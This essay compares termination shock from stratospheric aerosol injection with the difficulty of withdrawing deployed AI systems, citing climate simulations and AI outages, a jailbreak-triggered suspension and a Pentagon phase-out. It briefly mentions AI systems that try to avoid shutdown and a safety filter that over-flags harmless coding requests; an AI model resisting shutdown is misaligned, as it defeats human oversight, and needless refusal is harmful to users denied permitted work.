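# Lessons from solar geoengineering governance for AI systems that are hard to withdraw

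## Solar geoengineering and AI deployments that are hard to withdraw

Solar geoengineering, which many scientists call solar radiation modification (SRM), means deliberately reflecting a small share of sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. It would leave carbon dioxide in the air and offset some of the warming the gas causes, but only for as long as people kept the reflection going. People worry that a world that had cooled itself this way for fifty years, while carbon dioxide kept building up, might not be able to stop safely.

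Some AI systems raise a similar worry. A hospital or a tax office can build its daily work around one, shed the staff and software that used to do the job, and then discover a serious fault. Whether anyone can then withdraw the system depends largely on choices made before it was deployed. Geoengineering researchers have studied stopping as a problem in its own right, with its own models and vocabulary, so their work may help AI developers, customers and regulators. However, nobody has used solar geoengineering on a scale that would change the climate, so the field can offer arguments, simulations and a handful of small experiments, but no history of a deployment that somebody had to end.

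### How stratospheric aerosol injection would work

The most studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), which would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, into the stratosphere. The stratosphere begins about 8 km up near the poles and about 20 km in the tropics. Other proposals include spraying sea salt into low ocean clouds and putting mirrors in space. Parson and Keith (2024), in *Solar Geoengineering*, judge that only SAI with sulfur has a clear engineering path to a global effect within the next few decades.

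The Earth's temperature is stable when the planet absorbs as much energy from sunlight as it gives off as infrared radiation. Clouds, particles, air and ground reflect about 30% of incoming sunlight, and greenhouse gases hold back part of the outgoing infrared. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), the carbon dioxide added by people since pre-industrial times has shifted this balance by about 2.3 watts per square metre. Incoming sunlight averages roughly 340 watts per square metre over the globe, so reflecting an extra 1% of it would remove about 3.4 watts per square metre. A small change in reflection can therefore offset a large change in greenhouse gases, at least in the global average.

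In the usual design, aircraft release sulfur dioxide gas at an altitude of about 20 km. Over roughly a month, the gas oxidises and combines with water to form tiny droplets of sulfuric acid, which scatter sunlight as winds spread them around the globe. Droplets near the ground last a few days, while droplets at 20 km last more than a year and a half by Parson and Keith's figures, so the same cooling takes about a hundredth as much material at that height as it would near the ground.

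Volcanoes provide the closest natural test. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it threw a large mass of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.3°C at the peak. To hold the planet 1°C cooler, operators would have to inject roughly one Pinatubo's worth of the gas every year, according to the short version of the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*. (A single eruption cools the surface by less than 1°C because the droplets disappear before the oceans have had time to respond fully.) This would take a fleet of a hundred or more specialised aircraft. It would be cheap by the standards of climate policy. Parson and Keith estimate that halting further warming after 2030 would cost a few billion dollars a year, rising to about $10 billion in 2050, if emissions follow a moderately low path.

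SAI only masks warming. The carbon dioxide stays in the air and continues to acidify the oceans, and global rainfall drops by more than it would if emissions cuts had produced the same cooling. Worse, the reflective droplets disappear much sooner than the carbon dioxide. After the last flight, their concentration would fall to about 37% of its starting value in one to two years, and the reflective layer would be almost gone in three to six years. About 40% of a pulse of carbon dioxide leaves the air within 20 years and another 20% within a century, but a fifth is still there after a thousand years.

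Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) requires continuing flights, and if emissions stay above zero, more flights are needed each year to hold the same temperature. Nobody could know at the start how long the programme would last, because that depends on future emissions, on machines for removing carbon dioxide that don't yet exist at scale, and on how sensitive the climate turns out to be. Even "peak-shaving", which uses SAI only to reduce warming in the worst decades while emissions fall, might run for more than a hundred years. If the flights ended for good, more than half of the masked warming would probably return within ten years, a rebound known as termination shock. The Royal Society finds that a gap of a few months to a year should do little harm, provided that the flights resume.

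Scientists have known since the 1960s that people could cool the planet by making it more reflective, but the argument over governing the idea dates from 2006, when the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen published an essay on it. He argued that researchers should study the idea despite its dangers, because cuts in emissions might fall short. Some scientists had opposed publishing the essay. Several assessments followed, including the Royal Society's *Geoengineering the climate* in 2009. They advised against developing the technology or relying on it, but called for more research. Opponents replied that research would push the world towards deployment, and in 2022 some called for an international agreement never to use the technology. The politics researcher Zachary Dove points out that scientists and others in the Global North have done most to steer the debate throughout. *A Plan to Answer the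 Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) lists 45 pieces of research needed to judge whether anyone could use stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) responsibly. As of December 2026 the world has not decided whether to use it, as *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) notes.

### Three ways an AI deployment resists withdrawal

A modern AI model physically consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the computers that run it. A developer can host the model, which means keeping the file on servers it controls and answering requests over the internet, or make the model open-weight by publishing the file. People call both deployment, but withdrawing a hosted model is quite different from withdrawing an open-weight one.

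Sometimes nobody can recall an AI system after its release. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify them. If DeepSeek deleted its own copy, the downloaded copies would still work. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out, with nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex plants.

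In other cases the operator could switch the system off quickly, but people who depend on it would suffer. Their ability to do without the system has shrunk or never developed. This dependence can be economic, as when a firm no longer employs anyone who can do the work by hand. It can also be emotional. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in August 2025, protests from users who had grown attached to it led the company to restore it for paying subscribers within days.

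Other systems stay in use because nobody with the power to stop them wants to, even though the disruption would be bearable. TikTok, whose main product is an AI system that picks the next video, is one example. In 2024, the US Congress passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement that year while his administration negotiated a sale. Profit creates the same reluctance inside a company, since the people who could retire a model often depend on it for revenue.

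These three obstacles don't exhaust the ways in which a system can become hard to unplug. A longer list has six entries:

- it gains power too fast for anyone to react
- its power, or its harmful effects, escape notice
- it has backups and no single point of failure
- other valuable things depend on it
- it has defences, which may be legal or rhetorical as well as physical
- it spreads, by copying or by growth

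Once an open-weight model has been copied and backed up, no one can recall it. The defences against withdrawing today's systems are mostly political and commercial, since they consist of lawyers, lobbyists and loyal users. Rapid or concealed deployment doesn't prevent anyone from shutting a system down, but it delays the decision until dependence or copying has made withdrawal harder.

Very few of the obstacles on this list require an AI system that tries to avoid shutdown. Engineers add backups because customers want a reliable service, and companies seek adoption because it is profitable. The obstacles also reinforce one another. People who depend on a system for their livelihood or comfort have a reason to fight its removal, so dependence tends to lead to political resistance later.

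By these standards, SAI is mechanically easy to stop. If the aircraft were grounded, the droplets would fall out of the sky on their own. Only dependence and politics would make SAI hard to withdraw, so its lessons apply only to AI systems that are hard to withdraw for those reasons.

### SAI and AI, point by point

The answers below describe typical cases, but the harm from stopping a model depends on its use. Stopping a model that routes ambulances would do more harm than stopping one that drafts marketing copy.

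| | SAI | Hosted model | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the deployment hides | Warming from greenhouse gases | Loss of the people, skills and systems that did the work before | The same loss |
| How soon harm follows a stop | After some months, then over a decade or two | Minutes to months, depending on the task | The developer has no way to stop it |
| Who benefits | The whole world, unevenly | Mainly the developer and its customers | Anyone who runs a copy |
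| Who could deploy it | About ten states | A small number of companies, for the most capable models | Anyone with suitable computers |
| Who can see the use | Other states | The developer | Nobody has the full picture |
| What keeps it going | Constant flights | Constant spending on computers, power and staff | Each user's own computer |
| How to scale it down | Inject less each year | Limit usage, drop some uses, set a retirement date | The developer can't |

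The comparison is most useful, and also most likely to mislead, when it concerns what a deployment hides. Under stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), greenhouse gases accumulate while the temperature stays pleasant. Under an AI deployment, fallback capacity (how much of the work people or other systems could do at once if the AI stopped) can shrink while the service works well. In both cases, visible performance doesn't show how bad a stop would be, but the causes differ. Carbon dioxide would build up with or without SAI, although many critics fear that SAI would weaken the effort to cut emissions and so add to the build-up. With AI, the deployment itself usually causes the loss of fallback capacity, because staff leave and the old software goes unmaintained when the new system works. This difference is hopeful, if anything, because a hospital can keep training people to do the work by hand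 without any other hospital's agreement, whereas no single country can bring the world's emissions to zero.

SAI seems to allow much more time to respond to an interruption than a hosted AI model does. Because the droplets linger and the oceans warm slowly, operators have months to get the aircraft flying again. A hosted model stops answering as soon as its servers stop, and the only buffer is whatever the customer has arranged, such as a second supplier, a paper procedure or a queue that can wait a few days. The disruption from an AI stop is likely to be more sudden, but also shorter. Restarting the servers restores the service at once, and a firm can rebuild a lost team in months or years, whereas an ecosystem that collapses under rapid warming may not come back.

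Who benefits matters mostly for politics. No method of solar geoengineering can make a large, lasting change to one region's climate without distant effects, so nobody can sell the cooling to subscribers and cut off those who don't pay. Parson and Keith infer that every country has a legitimate claim to a say. They also see the lack of strong commercial interests so far as one reason to trust the research, though a few firms have started promoting the technology for money. AI developers do sell to subscribers, who can leave one at a time. This makes partial withdrawal far easier than under SAI, where no country can opt out of the effects. But subscription revenue also gives developers a lasting reason to make leaving difficult.

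Few actors could run SAI at scale. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* (Horton, 2025) finds that ten states have the technical means to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century, but that only the United States and China could persist against strong opposition. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's similar finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate. The most capable hosted AI models also come from a few organisations, but these are mostly companies, which a state can regulate on its own territory more easily than it can restrain another state. Once a model's weights are published, many more actors can deploy it.

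Other governments would notice a large SAI programme well before it started, because the aircraft would take a decade or more to develop, and instruments should detect the droplets within days of the first injection. But governments could not quickly tell how the programme was affecting anyone's weather. According to the Royal Society, confidently detecting its effect on surface temperature might take decades, and longer for a single region. An AI deployment is closer to the reverse, because outsiders can't see who uses a hosted model or for what, while the customer may find out within a day whether it works. The developer has records of every request to a hosted model, but not of what others do with open weights.

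The AI columns differ most clearly in the last two rows of the table. SAI and a hosted model both run only while somebody pays for and operates them, so somebody is in a position to shut them down. Both can also be withdrawn gradually. An SAI programme could shrink over decades as greenhouse gas levels came down, and a developer can cap usage, close the riskiest uses first, or announce a retirement date a year ahead. Gradual withdrawal helps only if people use the time to cut emissions or to rebuild the fallback.

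Once a developer has released a model's weights openly, it cannot shut the model off or phase it out. The closest comparison in climate policy is probably carbon dioxide, which also persists without any effort from whoever released it, though old models become obsolete within years and carbon dioxide does not. The lessons of SAI about stopping therefore apply mainly to hosted models, and even a hosted model can't be recalled if somebody steals or leaks its weights. The permanence of open weights also protects customers, since those with their own copy keep their service if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or obeys a government order. Open weights thus reduce the risk of a sudden stop but increase the risk that nobody can retrieve a dangerous model. SAI offers no help in choosing between these risks, because nobody can copy it for free.

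### Whether analogies are any use

Geoengineering scholars have also started to draw lessons from AI. In *When Governance Lags*, Peterson and Nicholson (2026) introduce a series of comparisons for DSG, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, with AI, gene editing and carbon dioxide removal as the three cases. They expect to learn from AI about seeking security and exercising restraint, and about governing when several disruptive technologies arrive together. DSG's *Governance and Policy Resources* also recommend drawing lessons from genetically modified organisms and from space. The borrowing between AI and geoengineering could become circular, with two fields that have each governed rather little so far citing each other.

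The main objection to borrowing governance lessons from other technologies is that they are too different from AI. Critics have pressed this objection hardest against the comparison with nuclear weapons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works on that comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware built by states, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that consists largely of software inspectors can't easily detect. Private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Most of these differences would also count against comparing AI with SAI, which is one intervention with one physical purpose. SAI also lacks the eighty years of treaties, inspections and failures that nuclear governance offers to learn from.

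Hatz replies that most of the 43 works don't need the two domains to be alike. Some use borrowed concepts, such as deterrence, to describe where AI differs. Others draw warnings from history. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international body, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and rivals would probably see a proposal that froze one country's lead in AI the same way. Scholars have also learned from comparisons that fit poorly. Those who asked whether the International Atomic Energy Agency could serve as a model for AI found that software is much harder to monitor than uranium, and several turned to controlling advanced chips, which, unlike software, are physical objects.

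This reply is correct but a little too lenient, because if similarities and differences both count as lessons, no comparison can fail. A stricter standard would use the analogy to find questions and require evidence about AI to answer them. For example, climate scientists ask how soon harm would begin after stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) stopped, and they can give a figure in months. That figure is of no use to someone who runs a payroll system on a hosted model, but the question is useful, and that person may never have asked it. The analogy will also miss some important questions. Most SAI scenarios involve one coordinated programme with one global effect, so they give no reason to ask what happens when ten thousand customers, each making a sensible decision independently, come to rely on the same supplier.

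## Estimating the harm of a sudden stop: termination shock in climate science

To estimate the effects of suddenly stopping SAI, climate scientists run two simulations with the same rise in greenhouse gases. In one of them, SAI reflects some sunlight for several decades and then stops. That simulated world soon becomes almost as warm as the one without SAI, so the extra harm comes mainly from how fast it warms. Farmers, cities and wildlife get a decade or two to adapt instead of half a century.

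### Simulating a permanent stop

*The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) is the widest comparison, covering 11 climate models that ran the same experiment. Carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level, and the modellers dimmed the sun just enough to offset the added carbon dioxide's warming, a common shortcut that leaves out the particles. After 50 years, the simulated worlds had warmed by an average of 0.12°C with dimming, compared with 1.33°C without it. The modellers then restored the sun to full strength and ran the simulations for another 20 years.

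Temperatures rose quickly in every model. In the decade after the stop, they rose on average 4.1 times as fast as in the runs without dimming, with individual models ranging from 2.4 to 7.0. The temperature gap between the two sets of runs shrank to 37% of its original size in about six years. Global rainfall increased and Arctic sea ice retreated, but the models differed on where the rain would fall and whether plants would grow faster or slower. Jones and colleagues stress that these runs are not forecasts. The factor of four holds only for this rise in carbon dioxide and this stopping date.

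McCusker, Armour and colleagues (2014), in *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management*, simulated the particles themselves, using a single climate model with very high emissions. In 2035, when the simulated planet was about 2°C warmer than before industrialisation, they added enough sulfate to the stratosphere to bring back the temperatures of the late twentieth century. They added more each year to offset the warming from rising greenhouse gases, then removed all of it at once in 2060. The planet warmed by nearly 4°C over the next 30 years, compared with less than 2°C over the same period without added sulfate. In the first 20 years it warmed by 1.16°C per decade, about six times the observed rate since 1975.

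Land warmed faster than the oceans. The average 20-year summer trend on land was 4.5 times the typical spread of such trends in simulations of the twentieth century. In many tropical regions where people already struggle to get enough food, it was more than six times that spread. More than 40% of the land that warmed also became drier. McCusker explained in the University of Washington's *Embarking on geoengineering then stopping would speed up global warming* (2014) that the final temperature would be roughly the same as without geoengineering, but living things would have very little time to adapt.

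The harm from a sudden stop depends heavily on emissions. McCusker and colleagues used a simpler model to vary the emissions, the length of the programme and the sensitivity of the climate to greenhouse gases. With very high emissions, stopping after 20 years of SAI led to warming of 0.2–0.6°C per decade over the following two decades, about the same as in a world that had never used SAI. After 80 years, the range was 0.6–2°C per decade. With strong emissions cuts, the rate stayed below about 0.4°C per decade regardless of when the stop came or how sensitive the climate was. The rate depended mainly on how much greenhouse warming the stop exposed at once. McCusker and colleagues point out that SAI would be most useful in the same high-emissions world in which stopping it would be most dangerous.

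Ecologists convert these rates of warming into climate velocity, the speed at which a species would have to move, usually towards a pole or uphill, to stay at its accustomed temperature. *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026), from the information site SRM360, describes one such estimate. The researchers assumed moderate emissions and yearly injections of a quarter as much sulfur dioxide as Pinatubo released, starting in 2020 and stopping abruptly in 2070. After the stop, a typical land species would have to move about 10 km a year, nearly three times as fast as under the same emissions without SAI. Animals have shifted their ranges by about 1.7 km a year in response to recent warming. This programme was much smaller than the one McCusker simulated, so the threat to wildlife doesn't depend on an extreme scenario.

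In all these experiments, SAI stops instantly and never resumes. Modellers reasonably choose this because a large, permanent stop gives the clearest signal. It is also the worst case, and simulating it does not show how likely it is.

### When a stop becomes a shock

*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) defines termination shock as "a rapid and substantial rise in global temperatures" after solar geoengineering ceases. It concludes that a shock would occur only if the programme was masking a lot of warming, ended suddenly, and stayed off for many months or longer.

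Whether an amount of hidden warming counts as large depends on how fast the planet can warm before the change becomes dangerous, and scientists have no agreed figure for that rate. Warming peaks at around 0.2°C per decade in an optimistic scenario with deep emissions cuts, and at around 0.5°C per decade with very high emissions. Parker and Irvine set their limit at 0.2°C of extra warming per decade, following Kosugi's 2013 proposal.

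They then need to know how much of the hidden warming comes back in ten years. When modellers change the planet's energy balance in one step, about half of the eventual temperature change arrives within a decade and about three quarters within a century. The rest takes longer still because the deep ocean warms so slowly. So, roughly:

extra warming in the first decade = ½ × masked cooling

If the left side may not exceed 0.2°C, the masked cooling may not exceed 0.4°C. An operator whose programme stays below 0.4°C could ground the whole fleet immediately and permanently without breaching the limit.

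This threshold is rough because it depends on what "masked cooling" means. The figure of one half is a share of the warming that would eventually occur, after centuries. If "masked cooling" instead means the temperature gap, on the day of the stop, between the world with SAI and the same world without it, the gap closes faster, because the world without SAI hasn't finished warming either. At the average rate in the simulations that Jones and colleagues compared, about 80% of the gap would close within ten years, which would lower the threshold to 0.25°C. Parker and Irvine say only "a few tenths of a degree", which is probably as precise as the estimate should be.

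### The buffer period

Parker and Irvine use the term "buffer period" for the time between a stop and the start of serious harm. Its length depends on how long the particles last and how slowly the planet warms without them.

The number of particles falls with an e-folding time of about one year, so the share left after *t* years is e^(−*t*). About 92% remain after one month, and half remain after a little over eight months.

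The planet also warms slowly once the reflection is gone. If all of it vanished instantly, about 7% of the eventual warming would occur within a month and about a quarter within a year.

If a programme masks 1°C of eventual warming, the warming in the early months after a sudden stop is at most 1°C multiplied by the share of the particles lost so far and by the share of the eventual warming that losing them all at once would have caused by then. The actual warming is lower because most of the lost particles fell out only recently and the planet has had little time to react.

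| Time since the last flight | Particles left | Warming caused by the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | less than 0.01°C |
| 8 months | about half | less than 0.13°C |
| 1 year | 37% | less than 0.16°C |
| 10 years | almost none | about 0.5°C |
| 100 years | none | about 0.75°C |

If the flights never resume, this is a termination shock by Parker and Irvine's definition. Warming of 0.5°C in a decade is two and a half times their limit, and it would add to any warming from new emissions at the time. If the 1°C is instead the gap on the day of the stop, warming over ten years is nearer 0.8°C. But almost none of this warming happens in the first few months, so an operator who resumes flights by then avoids nearly all the harm.

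Farley and colleagues simulated an interruption of this kind in 2024. In the scenario that SRM360 draws from their results, SAI begins in 2035 and holds global warming at 1.5°C while greenhouse gases keep accumulating. If SAI stops permanently, most of the masked warming returns within about a decade. A one-year interruption removes 20% of the cooling, which then recovers quickly. A programme masking 1°C would temporarily lose about 0.2°C of cooling. This is slightly more than the one-year figure in the table, probably because the planet keeps warming after flights resume until the reflective layer has built up again. The result fits the Royal Society's judgement that a gap of up to a year should do little harm.

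The length of the buffer depends on the technology. Sea-salt particles sprayed into low clouds wash out within days, so if a cloud-brightening programme stopped, there would be only weeks before the planet warmed substantially. SRM360 notes that a power grid has almost no buffer, because people feel a blackout immediately.

### Whether SAI could ever be stopped

People could end a small solar geoengineering programme overnight. They could interrupt a large one for a few months, or end it for good by reducing the injections slowly, which at 0.2°C per decade would take 50 years for each degree of cooling. The claim that "once started, solar geoengineering cannot be stopped," which the news site Common Dreams quotes from a 2021 European Parliament briefing, is therefore wrong as stated. Many academics and journalists have made similar claims.

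The briefing then assumes that emissions continue, and in that case the claim is partly right. A slow wind-down avoids the shock but not the warming, since the temperature still rises to the level set by the greenhouse gases. To end SAI and stay cool, people would first have to remove those gases from the air. If they never did, McCusker and colleagues warn, they might have to continue SAI for millennia. A wind-down could also take too long to be realistic. A programme that masked 4°C would need two centuries at that pace, and governments rarely stick to any plan for so long. A fair version of the claim would be that nobody could safely stop a large programme quickly.

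### Why experts still disagree about the risk

Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) lists termination shock among three global catastrophic risks that geoengineering poses. In June 2026, Robock's *'Termination shock'* (2026), a message to a geoengineering mailing list, shared a newspaper article by four prominent climate scientists: Raymond Pierrehumbert, Julia Slingo, Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte. They put termination shock first in their headline and asked readers to trust their "expert warnings on geoengineering's planetary risks". Pierrehumbert had held this concern for years. Parker and Irvine had already cited a 2015 article of his when listing commentators who believed that solar geoengineering would have to continue for centuries or longer.

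Parker and Irvine take the danger seriously, but they think earlier writers exaggerated its likelihood by looking only at how bad it would be. If a few countries kept spare aircraft, only a worldwide calamity could keep SAI off for long. Nearly everyone would also want it restarted, including many who had opposed it at first, just as people who campaign against a nuclear power station want it decommissioned carefully, not shut down by a meltdown. A country that blamed SAI for a drought and demanded an immediate end would have to prefer the shock to the drought, and then impose that preference on every other country able to fly the aircraft.

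Some researchers who study catastrophes, however, worry about just such a worldwide calamity. In 2013 Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe", in which a nuclear war or a pandemic disables SAI and the survivors then face rapid warming as well. The warming could conceivably finish off a humanity that would have survived the first disaster alone. Nuclear war would be especially harmful because smoke from burning cities would chill a planet that SAI had already cooled, and temperatures would rise sharply a few years later, once both the smoke and the particles were gone.

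Parker and Irvine find this argument compelling, but reply that SAI isn't special, since a calamity on that scale would also disrupt farming and medicine. This reply is weak, because a world that already depends on farms and hospitals has even more reason not to depend on another system that could fail at the same time. A better reply is that a world without SAI would already be hot when the war came. Its survivors would avoid the sudden warming only because they had lived with the heat for decades, and nobody has shown which world would recover better.

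In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) classify the double catastrophe as a latent risk, one that lies dormant under one set of conditions and becomes active under another. They argue that SAI would make the likely climate outcomes milder and the unlikely ones much worse. They also doubt that governments would restart SAI just because it was cheap and obviously worthwhile. They point out that vaccine production fell short during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though another 3 billion doses would have brought benefits of about $17.4 trillion at a cost of $18–120 billion.

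They add that catastrophes are not as rare as people like to think. One model puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one would be about 36% over 50 years and about 60% over a century. Estimates like this are very uncertain. For a severe solar storm in the next decade or so, Tang and Kemp cite figures from 0.46% to 20.3%. Even a nuclear war might leave someone able to restart the flights. But an SAI programme might well run for a century, so a yearly risk that looks negligible to the people who launch it may not be negligible over its lifetime.

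The two sides mostly agree about the physics. Tang and Kemp accept the buffer period and think a small, well-coordinated programme would pose negligible risks. Parker and Irvine accept that permanently ending a large programme would be very damaging. Their disagreement about severity is mostly about which programme the world would get. Tang and Kemp expect governments to turn to SAI late and in an emergency, when there is a lot of warming to mask and little cooperation. Parker and Irvine think a modest programme could still be useful.

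Their estimates of likelihood differ mainly because they trust institutions to different degrees. Parker and Irvine's argument assumes only that governments will avoid what they call "wanton irrationality". They have shown that termination shock is avoidable, but not yet that people would avoid it. They concede that the people responsible for the flood defences of New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear plant didn't take sufficient precautions, and they call for research into where societies protect important infrastructure and where they fail to. That research would do more to settle the disagreement than another simulation of a permanent stop.

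Some critics would not accept even a small chance of a sudden stop. A contributor to the Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment notes that one would be worse for global biodiversity than never using SAI, and asks whether anyone should consider starting without a guarantee against it. No large technology could meet that standard, which also leaves out the harm that SAI might prevent in the meantime, for example to coral reefs. It makes more sense to ask how much warming a particular programme would mask, and who could restart it in time.

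### The same test for other technologies

Nothing in the three conditions is specific to the climate. Anyone who relies on a technology can ask:

- How large is the problem that it is currently hiding?
- How suddenly could it stop?
- How long could it stay off, compared with the buffer period?

The size of the hidden problem is easy to confuse with the technology's usefulness. A hospital's electricity supply is enormously useful, but the size of the hidden problem is how much care would fail without it, and little would if the hospital has a good generator. For an AI service, the hidden problem would be the work that nobody else could now do.

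To answer the question about size, someone also has to set a limit, as in the climate case, on how much loss the people affected could absorb and how quickly. Parker and Irvine had to borrow their limit of 0.2°C per decade because no accepted one existed, and other fields will often be in the same position. A rough limit is still better than none, because without one nobody can tell whether a loss is large enough to count as a shock.

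The harm from an outage depends on how long it lasts relative to the buffer. A six-month outage is harmless if the buffer lasts a year but disastrous if it lasts a day. The comparison should use the longest plausible outage, including the time needed to find the fault, agree on a response and restart the system. Restarting SAI might take only a few months if aircraft and crews were ready. If it required designing and building new aircraft, the buffer would run out years before injections could resume.

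Estimates of the harm from stopping also go out of date. In the high-emissions runs by McCusker and colleagues, SAI held the planet's energy balance at the same level in year 80 as in year 20, so people living under it would have noticed little difference. But stopping SAI exposed about 1 watt per square metre of hidden heating in year 20 and more than 5 in year 80.

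## What has happened when AI systems were withdrawn

Developers and governments have withdrawn AI systems several times, and the systems also break down on their own. In most of these cases people found a substitute quickly, and hardly anyone measured the harm. The cases still allow rough answers to the three questions about size, suddenness and duration.

### The buffer of an AI service

An invented example shows how to calculate the buffer. Suppose an office receives 100 benefit claims a day and an AI system does much of the work. If the system stops, the staff can handle 60 claims a day, so the backlog grows by 40. Suppose also that 200 claims can wait without anybody coming to harm. Then:

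buffer = safe backlog ÷ (daily claims − claims staff can handle) = 200 ÷ (100 − 60) = 5 days

If a replacement takes 14 days to arrive, 560 claims will be waiting by then, 360 more than the safe backlog of 200. The harm continues after the outage ends, because the office has to clear the old claims as well as the new ones. If it can then handle 120 claims a day, the backlog shrinks by 20 a day and takes another 18 days to fall back to 200. The office would therefore be above its safe backlog for 27 days, made up of the last 9 days of the outage and the 18 days after it.

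The result depends heavily on fallback capacity:

| Claims staff can handle per day | Buffer | Claims above the safe backlog after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | about 14 days | none |
| 60 | 5 days | 360 |
| 40 | 3.3 days | 640 |
| 20 | 2.5 days | 920 |

While the AI works, output is 100 claims a day in every row. The formula also applies only if the work can wait. Emergency callers can't wait, so any shortfall does harm within minutes if an AI system that routes ambulances fails.

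### Stops that lasted hours or weeks

On 10 June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and for more than ten hours some ChatGPT users got error messages or slow answers. For most of them this was a nuisance, and they could use a competitor's chatbot in the meantime. Switching was harder on 18 November 2025, when a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for much of the web, made both ChatGPT and its competitor Claude unreachable for many users for several hours. Customers who kept one as a backup for the other found that both depended on Cloudflare.

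A longer stop came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, after the government learned of a jailbreak (a technique for getting past a model's safeguards), the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it would disable both models for every customer, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

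Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let about a hundred American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a cybersecurity newsletter. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly 19 days after it became unavailable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model returned with a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

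Most customers had an obvious substitute. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), and so did its competitors' models. Cosmic, which sells software for managing websites, switched its automated agents to Opus 4.8 during the stop, according to its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*. When Fable 5 returned, the company left the agents on Opus 4.8 and recommended the older model for most work. Cosmic has a commercial reason to make the episode look painless, but it probably would not have recommended the older model if losing Fable 5 had caused serious problems.

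Cybersecurity specialists were more worried, and nearly 150 of them signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports their fear that the order would leave American defenders weaker than their attackers. This was a forecast, made four days into the stop. In its defence of Fable 5, Anthropic said it had tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the disputed report. If so, defenders could get that sort of help elsewhere, which partly undercuts the forecast. But Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, so its partners did lose something that no competitor sold. There is no public count of the flaws that went unfixed as a result.

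Under the three-part test, this stop was sudden and, at 19 days, lasted longer than many customers' buffers. But it exposed very little, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days and no office had yet had time to reorganise around it. Recalling a model after two years of use could be much more painful.

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the first two working days of the ban, the Italian programmers' output fell by about 50%. It then recovered, while Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

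The same two researchers later studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a more mixed picture than this apparent large shock and quick recovery. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, and perhaps it was still slowing some beginners down. The first study's figure is much more dramatic, but it shouldn't be quoted without the second study's results.

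### The Pentagon's seven-month phase-out

The US Department of Defense had used Claude for longer and built more around it. Anthropic announced a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks. Staff used it to summarise intelligence, search large datasets and write software. It also ran inside Maven, a platform that the contractor Palantir made for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting.

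Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a risk to the military's supply chain and giving the department six months to remove Anthropic's products. That deadline would have fallen on 27 August. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that a memo of 6 March moved it to 2 September, and a nearly identical memo of 2 April moved it to 29 September.

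The department allowed exceptions. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes an expert who expected "a flurry of waiver requests", and CBS News reports that only the department's chief information officer could grant them. She would consider only mission-critical work with no viable alternative. On 5 October the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The report came a little over seven months after Hegseth's announcement and more than five weeks after his original deadline. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI replaced Claude.

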